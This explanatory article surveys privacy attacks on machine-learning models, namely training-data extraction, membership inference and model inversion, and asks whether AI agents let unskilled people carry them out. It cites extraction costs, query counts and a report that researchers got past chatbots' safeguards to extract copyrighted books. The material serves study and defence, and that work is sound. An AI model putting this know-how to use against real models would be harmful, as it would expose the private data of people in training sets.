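# AI agents as privacy attackers: can unskilled people now get training data out of AI models?

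## The attacks, the attacker and what "practical" means

A privacy attack on a machine-learning model uses the model to learn about its training data. For example, a hospital, bank or AI company might train a model on records it means to keep private and then let outsiders use it, and an attacker could infer details of those records from the model. The best-known line of this research began in 2014. For most of the time since, attackers had to be able to write machine-learning code, train models and interpret the resulting statistics. AI agents, which write and run code on request, may have lowered that barrier, though how much depends on the attack and the model.

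### How a model comes to memorize its training data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the training text becomes more probable. It does this for one-off facts as well as useful patterns. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a model could do best on its training objective by memorizing what follows every passage.

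Some of the information a model stores is harmless. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the start of a San Francisco street address, it filled in a correct zip code, which appears on many web pages. By contrast, a model that has stored a phone number from a single page has information about a specific training example, beyond what general patterns would let it guess. From here on, "memorization" means only this second kind of storage.

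An experiment in *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows when models memorize data instead of learning a rule. The researchers wrote fictitious files on job applicants and trained models to produce each applicant's portal number. In the easy version, a simple rule linked the number to other details in the file, and the models learned it and memorized almost nothing. In the harder versions, the models never found the rule, so training could reduce their errors only by tying each number to the applicant's name and ID. Real phone numbers are like the harder versions, since nobody can work one out from the owner's name.

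The same team found that memorization keeps growing after a model has stopped improving on unseen text. Stopping the training at that point, as careful developers do, prevented much of this memorization. Stopping early helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise predictable text, and most personal information fits that description. Only differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the finished model, provides a guarantee, and it has drawbacks.

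The amounts vary widely with the kind of data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights separately on six kinds of text, using a million short passages of each. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of text. They then gave the model the opening of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. It did so for about 150 of the general web passages (0.015%) and about 46,000 of the emails from the collapsed energy company Enron (4.6%). Much of the memorization in emails and chat logs comes from repeated and templated text, so the 46,000 email passages can't all be assumed to contain secrets.

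Repetition isn't always necessary, though. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. For the frequent passages, the rest of the training kept pushing the model away from the stored text, and further copies had to restore it. The rare ones met little such interference and stayed memorized after a few appearances. The team looked at only 32 passages of each kind, so this is evidence about a mechanism and doesn't show how common such passages are. They also saw memorized passages diverge from the others within the first 1% of training, which fits poorly with Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' view that models learn shared patterns first and individual details later. But the two teams studied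 different things. Eichin's team followed models from the start of their training on a huge general corpus and picked out passages that the finished model had memorized.

Model size also matters, though the findings differ. In Borkar and colleagues' tests, a model ten times larger memorized roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size once they stopped training at the right moment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can hold at most about 3.6 bits per weight. For the largest GPT-2, that is about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes of training text, so most of the text could not be reproduced word for word.

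### Four attacks

Data extraction means making a model output a passage or detail that it memorized. For example, if a shop fine-tunes a support chatbot on old customer tickets, a stranger might get the chatbot to print a former customer's phone number.

Membership inference means working out whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model on its HIV patients, and an employer with a copy of one applicant's blood results concludes from the model's behaviour that those results were in the training set. The employer now knows the diagnosis, even though the model has output no new text. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, likewise notes in its guidance that membership reveals little when the training data covers the general population and a great deal when it covers people with HIV or dementia.

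Model inversion uses a model's outputs or weights to rebuild inputs like those in its training data. For example, if an office has a door camera that recognises staff, someone with a staff list and access to the recognition model could produce a likeness of a person on the list. The likeness is approximate and may not resemble any single photograph the office holds.

Attribute inference uses a model to guess a sensitive trait that the model was not built to report. If a lender's model sets credit limits from income, postcode and marital status, a colleague who knows your income, postcode and limit can try each marital status in the model and see which one gives that limit.

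Sources name these attacks differently. The ICO classes a case much like the lender's as model inversion, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attribute inference as a separate attack. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribute inference" more broadly, for a language model guessing a person's age or location from what they write, which requires no memorized data.

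The naming reflects a real dispute about what counts as a leak from the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that if a trait and an outcome go together across a population, any model that has learned this lets people guess the trait for everyone, including those whose data wasn't used to train it. No way of handling the training set can prevent that. They count as a leak only the extra accuracy an attacker gets on people in the training data compared with people outside it, which seems right.

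### Where the attacks came from

This line of research started with *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studied models that suggest a dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background and genes. The models were trained on 2,644 patients. Using a model together with a patient's known dose and background, the researchers guessed genetic markers with up to 22 percentage points more accuracy than population frequencies allow. They called this model inversion, though by the definitions above it is attribute inference. The guesses were about 4% more accurate for patients in the training set than for others, and by Shokri and colleagues' argument only that small gap counts as a leak about those patients.

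A year later, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, described a search for the image that a face-recognition model would match to a given name with the highest confidence. On one of three models, the best human judges could use these images to pick the right person from a line-up close to 95% of the time, and all judges together scored above 80%. Results on the other two models were worse. The 95% figure is widely cited, and the ICO repeats it without these qualifications.

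Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a given record was in a model's training data. They trained reference models to stand in for the target, knowing which records each had been trained on, and used them to learn how a model's confidence differs between those records and others. On models built from 10,000 shopping records with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, their median accuracy was 94% and 74%, respectively. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was above 70%.

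Then Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model could output its training text verbatim even though it performed almost as well on new text as on its training text, which many researchers had taken as a sign of safety. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and ranked it by signs of memorization, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a second language model. Of the 1,800 top candidates, more than 600 were exact copies from the training data. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that extraction can reduce to membership inference, the older attack, because the attacker generates many passages and then tests which were in the training set.

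In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from open models and found a way to make ChatGPT, a commercial product, emit training data at 150 times its normal rate (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares attacks with ordinary use on three models whose full training data is public. Near-verbatim copying was 4 to 57 times higher when the models were attacked with the opening of a training document than when they were given everyday sentences. With no prompt, the models copied about as much as under attack in three of four pairings of model and dataset, but most of that text was software licences, code and templates.

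### What the attacker can see, and who the attacker is

Attackers get the most access from a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor its use. Some services give less access but return output probabilities, the confidence numbers that accompany an answer. The most restricted services, including most consumer chatbots, return only answers. Security writing often describes both kinds of service as black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but not the weights.

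How well an attack works can depend on how much access the attacker has. The face attack worked because recognition services commonly returned a confidence score along with the name. Fredrikson and colleagues thought it would seem impossible with the name alone. In the same work, they tried the warfarin method on a published model built from a lifestyle survey. It would have led an attacker to conclude wrongly, almost 60% of the time, that a respondent had watched pornography. The model's downloadable description also included counts of how many respondents matched each answer path. A new version of the attack that used those counts produced no false positives for people known to be in the survey.

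An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. A chatbot without tools can explain how membership inference works, but an agent can write the program, run it, fix the errors and return a result. This matters most for unskilled attackers, who can describe a goal and pay for an AI service but could not write or tune the attack alone. They usually can't check the agent's work either, so if it wrongly reports that a record was in the training data, they have no easy way to find out.

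### Four conditions

An attack has to meet four conditions to be practical for an unskilled attacker, whatever its published success rate and even if a specialist could use it.

1. It succeeds often enough to be believed. Even in Carlini and colleagues' best configuration a third of the candidates were not exact copies, and they could sort the true from the false because OpenAI checked for them. An outsider has no such help. Barmina and colleagues could check outputs themselves only because the training data was public, and indexing the largest dataset took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.
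2. It is affordable. Costs include the agent, the queries to the target and any reference models. The range is wide: the face attack often finished in seconds, while some measures of memorization call for training hundreds of models.
3. It needs no expertise and no hard-to-get material. Agents may supply the expertise. They can't conjure up the material, such as the blood results that membership inference starts from, or the warfarin dose of a particular patient.
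4. What it yields is worth having. The contact details from GPT-2 were already on the public web, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues chose that model, and they took whatever came out without targeting anyone. A software licence is worth nothing to a blackmailer. The same technique on a model fine-tuned on patient files could yield a diagnosis (what the law makes of such a leak is a separate matter from what it is worth to the attacker).

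Each attack below is judged against these conditions in this order. Reliability comes first because there is little point in working out the cost of an attack that returns guesswork. Value comes last because it depends on the particular model's training data, which often only the developer knows.

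## Testing how much training text a model gives up

In about five years, published attacks have gone from extracting scattered passages of training text to extracting whole books. But the headline percentages are a poor guide to what a particular model would leak, because researchers have mostly tested famous or often repeated text, which they could check against the original, and some have counted good guesses as leaks.

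### From passages to whole books

Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 passages of training text from GPT-2. The next big result came in 2023, when Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they counted an output as extracted only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) matched a collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest passage they extracted was slightly more than 4,000 characters, or about two pages of a book.

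Two years later, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues moved on to extracting entire books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short piece of its opening, with identical output on every run. This worked partly because the team had the weights and could control how the model picked each word.

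Commercial chatbots give outsiders much less control. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried four of them on 13 books. They gave each chatbot the opening of a book, had it carry on in steps and compared the output with the original. Only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words counted. For the same *Harry Potter* book they found:

| Chatbot | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact stretch | Queries to continue | Cost of those queries |
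|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The researchers first had to get past the companies' safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the 4.0% of the book they recovered from it came to about 3,200 words. A more intensive attempt, which gave the model more of the book's text, recovered more, so GPT-4.1 had memorized at least 4.0%.

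The *Harry Potter* result was close to the best case. The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the other tests recovered 10% or less. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, which made high recovery more likely. Extraction of one of the 13 books, a 2012 romance called *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four chatbots. The figures can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each comes from a single run with settings tuned to that chatbot.

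The team notified the four companies in September 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat interface. The method still worked on some of the systems in December. The percentages are for 2025 products and may not apply to the newer models the companies have since released.

Of the four conditions above, book extraction does well on cost and reliability but badly on value. A few dollars was enough to extract most of a novel from two of the chatbots, but Cooper's 2025 team remarked that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Extraction does well on reliability because anyone can buy the book and check the text against it, which won't be true of private data.

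### Names, addresses and phone numbers

Personal details are closer to what a privacy attacker wants. Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven open models whose training data includes the Enron emails. They counted an output as a leak only if it matched one of the 86,689 email addresses or 27,262 phone numbers that appear in that data. The largest model, GPT-J-6B, leaked an average of 374 distinct real addresses per run of 5,000 prompts, even though the prompts contained no text from any real email. Prompting with the opening words of real training emails instead raised that average only to 413, but it raised the average for phone numbers from 76 to 180.

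All 63 runs together took only 45.5 hours of graphics-processor time. But without the researchers' list, an attacker would have had to pick the 374 real addresses out of 4,963 that looked real, which is 7.5%. A smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, did much worse with prompts written to elicit contact details, producing 1,632 address-like strings per run, of which 27 were real. Some of the real addresses may not have come from memory because, as Makhlouf and colleagues point out, a model can produce a real address by following a company's usual pattern of first name, dot, surname.

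An attacker may be able to extract training data by prompting in a different language from the data's. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that lead up to someone's email address, phone number or Twitter handle ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information). Given these passages, GPT-J-6B correctly completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. The team then machine-translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. A web search for 200 translations of each type found no exact copies, so the translations were almost certainly not in the models' training data.

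Models trained on many languages still leaked a lot of personal data from translated passages. Llama 3.2 3B completed 548 Twitter handles from the English passages and 501 from the Italian ones. The multilingual models recovered up to 69% as many email addresses from translations as from English, while GPT-J-6B and two related models, trained mostly on English, recovered at most 17% as many. Phone numbers had the lowest rates overall, at 29% or less for every model. A developer who tests for leaks only in English could therefore miss some that are reachable in Italian.

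Changing the wording of the passages reduced extraction more than changing their language. When Nazare and colleagues rewrote the passages in different English words, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as they did with the original wording. When they also translated the rewritten passages, the models produced about a tenth of the original number. An attacker who knows only roughly what a web page said about someone is therefore in a much weaker position than one who has the page, but an attacker who has the page may already have the information they want, such as a phone number.

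A less alarming explanation for the transfer results is that a model may be able to guess some handles and email addresses in any language. People tend to build these from their names, which often appear in the passage. A model couldn't guess phone numbers this way, which fits the order in which the three types transferred (handles best, then emails, then phone numbers). Nazare and colleagues instead attribute the order to how regular and repetitive the surrounding text is, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

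*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case nearest to the shop's support chatbot, models fine-tuned to take bookings. During training, such a bot learns to write a short structured record of each conversation, for example the restaurant, the time, the number of guests and a phone number. The researchers had the bots generate many records and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data. Among the top-ranked candidates, at best 67% of single values and 26% of complete records were genuine. If the attacker already had part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for single values and over 70% for complete records.

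Those are best cases, and the method needs output probabilities, which many services withhold. The attacker would also need half of a person's booking record, which an outsider would rarely have, though a contractor or an ex-partner might. Still, the records are private and not on the web, and at the upper end the attacker would be right more often than wrong. For a developer who fine-tunes on customer conversations, this result is more worrying than the recovery of a novel.

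### Why famous text leaks more than a private record

Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each address occurs in the training data and how many the 63 runs recovered between them:

| Times the address occurs | Addresses in the data | Recovered in at least one run | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
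| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The rate barely changes up to 13 occurrences and then rises steeply. Phone numbers follow the same pattern, from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for the most frequent. An address in an email signature becomes frequent because every message and quoted reply repeats it. Each copy further trains the model to produce the same string.

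The same effect applies to famous books on a larger scale. Several of the collections that developers train on contain whole copies, and people quote the best passages all over the web. A private person's medical letter would probably appear only once in a training set, if at all. Eichin and colleagues showed that a model can memorize a passage after only a few appearances, but the three addresses out of 1,806 suggest that an outsider will seldom be able to extract such a passage.

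That rate comes from models trained on a very large general corpus and may not hold for a small fine-tuning set. According to the literature review in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), memorization depends on how often an example occurs relative to the size of the dataset, and on when in training it occurs. One customer's ticket among 20,000 is a far larger share of the data than one web page among billions. According to the same review, near-copies count too, so repeated copies of a template letter may still reinforce memorization of its text even if the name changes each time.

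According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), larger models and longer prompts also make extraction easier. The best evidence on size comes from Makhlouf and colleagues' tests of the Pythia models, which have the same training data and design and differ only in size. The model with 160 million weights produced 6 real addresses per run, and the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. A model nine times as large leaked about 40 times as many real addresses, a much steeper rise than Borkar and colleagues found for fine-tuned models. The larger models wrote more addresses overall, and a larger share of them were real.

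If repetition is the main driver, removing duplicates from the training data should help, and the studies reviewed in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* found that it does. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) found it especially easy to extract boilerplate, such as form emails, and highly distinctive text, where only a few continuations are plausible once the opening is known. But they warn that removing near-duplicates may make the remaining text more distinctive and raise the risk for the most vulnerable passages.

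The two sides disagree because they assume different attackers. Liu and colleagues assume one who already has the text leading up to the secret. Makhlouf and colleagues assume one who doesn't, and an address that occurs once in the training data is nearly safe from that attacker. Most unskilled attackers would resemble the second, so removing duplicates looks like the better choice, with a separate check on any record whose opening an insider could know.

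### Telling memorization from a good guess

Any of these counts could include text the model didn't memorize, because language models predict text well enough to sometimes produce a real sentence that was not in their training data. Many measurements, including those by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues on books, leave the reader to judge whether this could explain the matches. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces that judgement with a test based on control text, meaning comparable text known not to be in the training data.

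1. Collect the texts to test, and a set of controls that match them in source, format and length. For OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, the researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. Their 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024.
2. Split every passage into an opening and an ending, and score it by the probability that the model produces the real ending after the opening. Score the controls in exactly the same way.
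3. Decide on an acceptable rate of false alarms before looking at the scores, then read the threshold off the controls. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest control score.
4. Claim memorization only for texts that score above the threshold. For the rest, claim nothing.

The third step works because if a text was not in the training data and resembles the controls, its score is equally likely to land in any position among all the scores. With N controls, the chance that it beats the K-th highest of them is K/(N + 1). For K = 50 and N = 5,000, that is almost exactly 1%. A small set of controls therefore can't support a strict test. With 99 controls, the lowest false-alarm rate anyone can guarantee is 1 in 100.

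The simplest score checks whether the model's most likely continuation exactly matches the real ending. For endings of ten tokens (seven or eight words), OLMo 2 32B matched the endings of 377 of the 5,000 training passages, or 7.54%. A study without controls would report that as the extraction rate. But the model also matched 1.84% of the controls, which it can't have memorized. That is 24% of the rate for training passages, so good guessing alone would produce about a quarter of the apparent successes, though the test doesn't show which ones.

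With 50-token endings, the training rate fell to 0.74%, and the control rate was 0.04%. The control rate came from a single passage, which turned out to match text in the training data. Long matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of memorization. A finer version of the test, which uses the probabilities themselves, shows this more clearly. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, Cooper and colleagues could show memorization for 1.06% of the ten-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings.

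Controls also expose methods that only seem to extract training data. One published technique searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the search as a success if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It works on a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues made it work equally well on a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The technique therefore can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though the model may well have done so.

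Morris and colleagues, among others, conclude that extraction is poor evidence of memorization because models can reproduce text that was not in their training data. The OLMo figures suggest that they have a point about short matches but are wrong about long ones. Cooper and colleagues add that some of the supposedly unseen text in such studies probably had near-copies in the training data.

The test has limits. A text that scores below the threshold may still be memorized, because another prompt might bring it out. The false-alarm rate applies to each text separately, so someone who tests 10,000 unseen texts at 1% should expect about 100 false claims. That rate is also reliable only if the controls are good, and recent books can quote older ones. The control for *The Hunger Games* was a newer novel in the same series that quotes Edgar Allan Poe, and the researchers had to remove those lines.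 Some material, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, has no good control because the author is dead and can't write a new one.

The test matters most for short text, and most personal details are short. To apply it to the Enron addresses, a tester would measure how often the model produces addresses that follow the same naming pattern but belong to people at similar companies who are not in the training data. None of the studies of personal details described above sets its threshold this way. Their counts of real addresses are accurate as counts of exposed addresses, since a person is exposed whether the model memorized the address or guessed it, but they overstate memorization by an unknown amount.

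### How many queries it would take

A model can memorize text and still be very unlikely to produce it. Cooper and colleagues showed this by pairing books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorized if it scored higher than every passage in the paired later book, after removing quotations from older works. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

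The thresholds were tiny, however, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within a more realistic 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractable only if it passes the control test and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts.

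Liu and colleagues express the second requirement as a number, b. A service has level b for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to make it produce any one chosen passage of a given length. If the easiest passage to extract has probability p of appearing in response to one query, an attacker needs 1/p queries on average to get it, so b is log₂(1/p).

To estimate p, they run the protected text through the model once and record how it ranks each correct next token. They assume an attacker can tune the service well enough that a token ranked r-th has a 1 in r chance of coming out. If the model ranks every token of a ten-token passage first, p is 1 and b is 0, so the passage comes out on the first try. If it ranks each token second, p is (½)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and b is 10. If it ranks each token eighth, b is 30.

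What this means in money depends on the price of a query. The continuation queries that Ahmed and colleagues paid for in 2025 worked out at between 0.2 and 26 cents each, depending on the service and the amount of text. At one cent, a round figure within that range:

- b = 10 means about 1,000 queries, or $10. Nearly anyone can afford this.
- b = 30 means about 1.07 billion queries, or $10.7 million. At a thousand queries a second they would take 12 days, and a provider would have every chance to notice.

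These costs are averages. To be 99% sure of success, an attacker needs about 4.6 times as many queries, which cost about $47 at b = 10. Total cost is proportional to the price per query, so even a hundredfold fall in that price would leave b = 30 at about $107,000. Because each extra point of b doubles the cost, a developer can be quite wrong about the price per query and still judge correctly whether an attack is practical.

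Longer passages have a higher b, and larger models tend to have a lower one. Developers can also raise b after the main training. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 20% of the book passages could be extracted at b = 32. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to avoid reciting its sources, cut that share to 0.4%.

The measure overstates the risk in one way, because it assumes an attacker who has the whole text up to the protected passage and knows the ideal settings, which no real attacker does. But it understates the risk from someone who holds the weights, because they aren't limited to repeated sampling. Cooper and colleagues mention a method that reaches improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. A high b is therefore much more informative about a service that returns only answers, or a few probabilities, than about an open-weight model.

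It also says nothing about memorization by itself. Liu and colleagues found texts outside the training data that were just as cheap to produce, because they were predictable. A low b should be read together with a control test, or a developer will spend time protecting boilerplate. Nor does the count include the cost of recognising success. Among a thousand outputs at b = 10, the attacker should expect one that is right, and unless something marks it out, the other 1,023 look much the same. (Liu and colleagues also prove that differential privacy does not put a limit on extraction, so a developer who relies on it still needs to measure b.)

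An attacker who doesn't care whose data comes out may need far fewer queries. Suppose a company holds a million protected passages, each with b = 30, so extracting a particular one takes about a billion queries. In the worst case, the chances add up across the million passages (about 2 to the power 20), and b for extracting at least one passage falls to 30 − 20 = 10. That is about 1,000 queries, or $10 at one cent each. To keep the chance of leaking any passage to one in a million per query, the company would need b = 40 for each.

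## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Data extraction gives an attacker text they didn't have, while membership inference only confirms that a record they already hold was in the training data. That alone can reveal a diagnosis when the developer picked the records for a sensitive reason, as in the earlier example of the HIV clinic.

Researchers studied membership inference on medical datasets, calling it "tracing", before anyone applied it to machine-learning models. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that reliably identifying even a few people in such a dataset violates their privacy. Developers also run membership inference on their own models because it is the simplest way to measure leakage, so many auditors and regulators will first see it as a score in a company's report.

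### How the attack works

Training raises a model's confidence in the right answer for its training examples, so high confidence on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), in most attacks the attacker scores a record, usually by how well the model predicts it, and flags it as training data if the score passes a threshold. Early attacks used the same threshold for every record.

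Carlini and colleagues showed why a single threshold fails. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and ran the simple attack on an even mix of those and other photographs. It was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photographs it ranked most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were, which is slightly worse than chance. This happens because some photographs are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them. The attack was much better at ruling photographs out. None of the 1% that the model predicted worst were in the training data.

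Reference models correct for this by showing how hard each record is. In LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack the same team introduced, the attacker trains many reference models, half with the record in their training data and half without. LiRA fits a bell curve to each half's confidence levels on the record. The attacker then calculates how much more likely the target model's confidence on the record is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve.

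Suppose that, on a rescaled measure of confidence, the reference models trained without the record average 2 and those trained with it average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4.5 from the target model is then about 20 times more probable under the "with" curve. For an easy record the two curves nearly coincide, so the ratio stays close to 1 and LiRA does not flag the record. The curves tend to be further apart for unusual records, which change a model more when it is trained on them. In a clinic's model, a patient with a rare combination of results is therefore likely to be easier to detect than a typical one.

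LiRA's main drawback is that the attacker has to train new models for each batch of records. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence in the record is unusually high by comparison. In the 2021 tests it identified at most 20% fewer members, but it did much worse in the later tests described below.

### Reading the scores

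Papers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the attack separates the two groups perfectly. But the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those that would wrongly flag most non-members, which no attacker would use. The hit rate at 1% false alarms is the share of members the attack catches at a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, so guessing scores 1%.

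Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. They have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first reveals for certain whether some people were in the training data. The first attack's AUC would still be barely above 0.5.

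The same thing happens with real attacks. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the single-threshold attack was 78% accurate when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, but it caught essentially no members with false alarms limited to 0.1% of non-members. Under the same limit, Shokri and colleagues' original attack caught 1.6% of members and LiRA caught 27.6%, though their accuracies were 74.5% and 82.6%. On a small language model, LiRA was still 65.6% accurate but caught only 1.4% of members. High accuracy on a balanced test, such as Shokri and colleagues' 94%, therefore doesn't show that an attack can confidently identify anyone as a member. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a position paper, calls for broader benchmarks for language models.

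### How often an accusation is right

Even the hit rate doesn't tell an attacker how likely a flagged person is to be a member. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the candidates who are members. If the base rate is π, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, the share of accusations that are correct is πh / (πh + (1 − π)f). For an attack with an 8% hit rate at 1% false alarms, run on 10,000 candidates:

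| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The attack is the same in every row of the table. Researchers have mostly tested it on balanced sets, as in the last row. An employer who ran every job applicant through the HIV clinic's model would be near the top of the table, because few applicants would have been patients there. Nearly all of the applicants the attack flagged would be people the clinic had never treated, and they could still be denied the job. Not being flagged is also weak evidence, because the attack misses 92% of members. If half the candidates are members, someone it doesn't flag still has a 48% chance of being one.

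An attacker can be much more confident in a positive result if they already suspected the person was a patient. If an ex-partner has seen someone leave the clinic and thinks there is a 50% chance they are a patient, a positive result raises that to 89%. An imperfect attack therefore puts people most at risk when someone close to them suspects they are a patient and has a copy of their records.

Screening a large population needs a far stricter test. For 95% of accusations to be right when 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the hit rate must be about 1,900 times the false-alarm rate. With an 8% hit rate, that allows one false alarm per 23,500 non-members. Just to check that the attack is that strict, a tester would need at least that many comparable records known not to be in the training data, which a small clinic wouldn't have. (Differential privacy is the one defence that guarantees a ceiling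 on the hit rate at any given false-alarm rate.)

### LiRA on well-trained models

LiRA's published results rest on several assumptions that favour the attacker. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, removed them and reran the attack on photographs, traffic signs and shopping records. They trained the target models with the usual techniques against overfitting (fitting the training examples much better than new ones). They also made the attacker set the threshold using only reference models, since an outsider doesn't know which records the target was trained on.

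The table shows their results on the set of 10 kinds of photograph, with the threshold set to target one false alarm per 100,000 non-members. In the last row, the team also started from a model already trained on a much larger image collection.

| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Members caught | Correct if 1 in 100 is a member | Correct if 1 in 10 is | Correct if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
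| As in the 2021 work | 93.6% | 3.99% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| Also starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.08% | 49% | 71% | 91% |

Each model was trained on about 25,000 photographs, so the attack went from catching about 1,000 of them to about 20, while the model became more accurate. The percentages of correct accusations are averages over many models and vary widely between them. They fall partly because thresholds learned on reference models no longer fit the target model well, so the real false-alarm rate is higher than intended. When the intended rate was 0.1% instead, LiRA caught more members, but if 1 candidate in 100 was a member, only 51%, 22% and 5% of its accusations were right.

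Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. At the strictest setting, 4,833 photographs appeared on at least one run's list of vulnerable records, and only 367 appeared on all 12. A developer therefore can't use a single run to decide which records need protection. The ranking of records from most to least vulnerable was more stable. As they acknowledge, a list that changes with retraining doesn't mean that a particular deployed model is safe for the people in its training data.

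The paper concludes that the models most exposed to LiRA are the least suited to sensitive uses, because a good medical model shouldn't overfit. That argument is reasonable for a developer with plenty of data, but weaker for a clinic with a few hundred patients and some rare conditions. The paper concedes that scarce or unbalanced data can bring overfitting back, and none of its datasets is medical.

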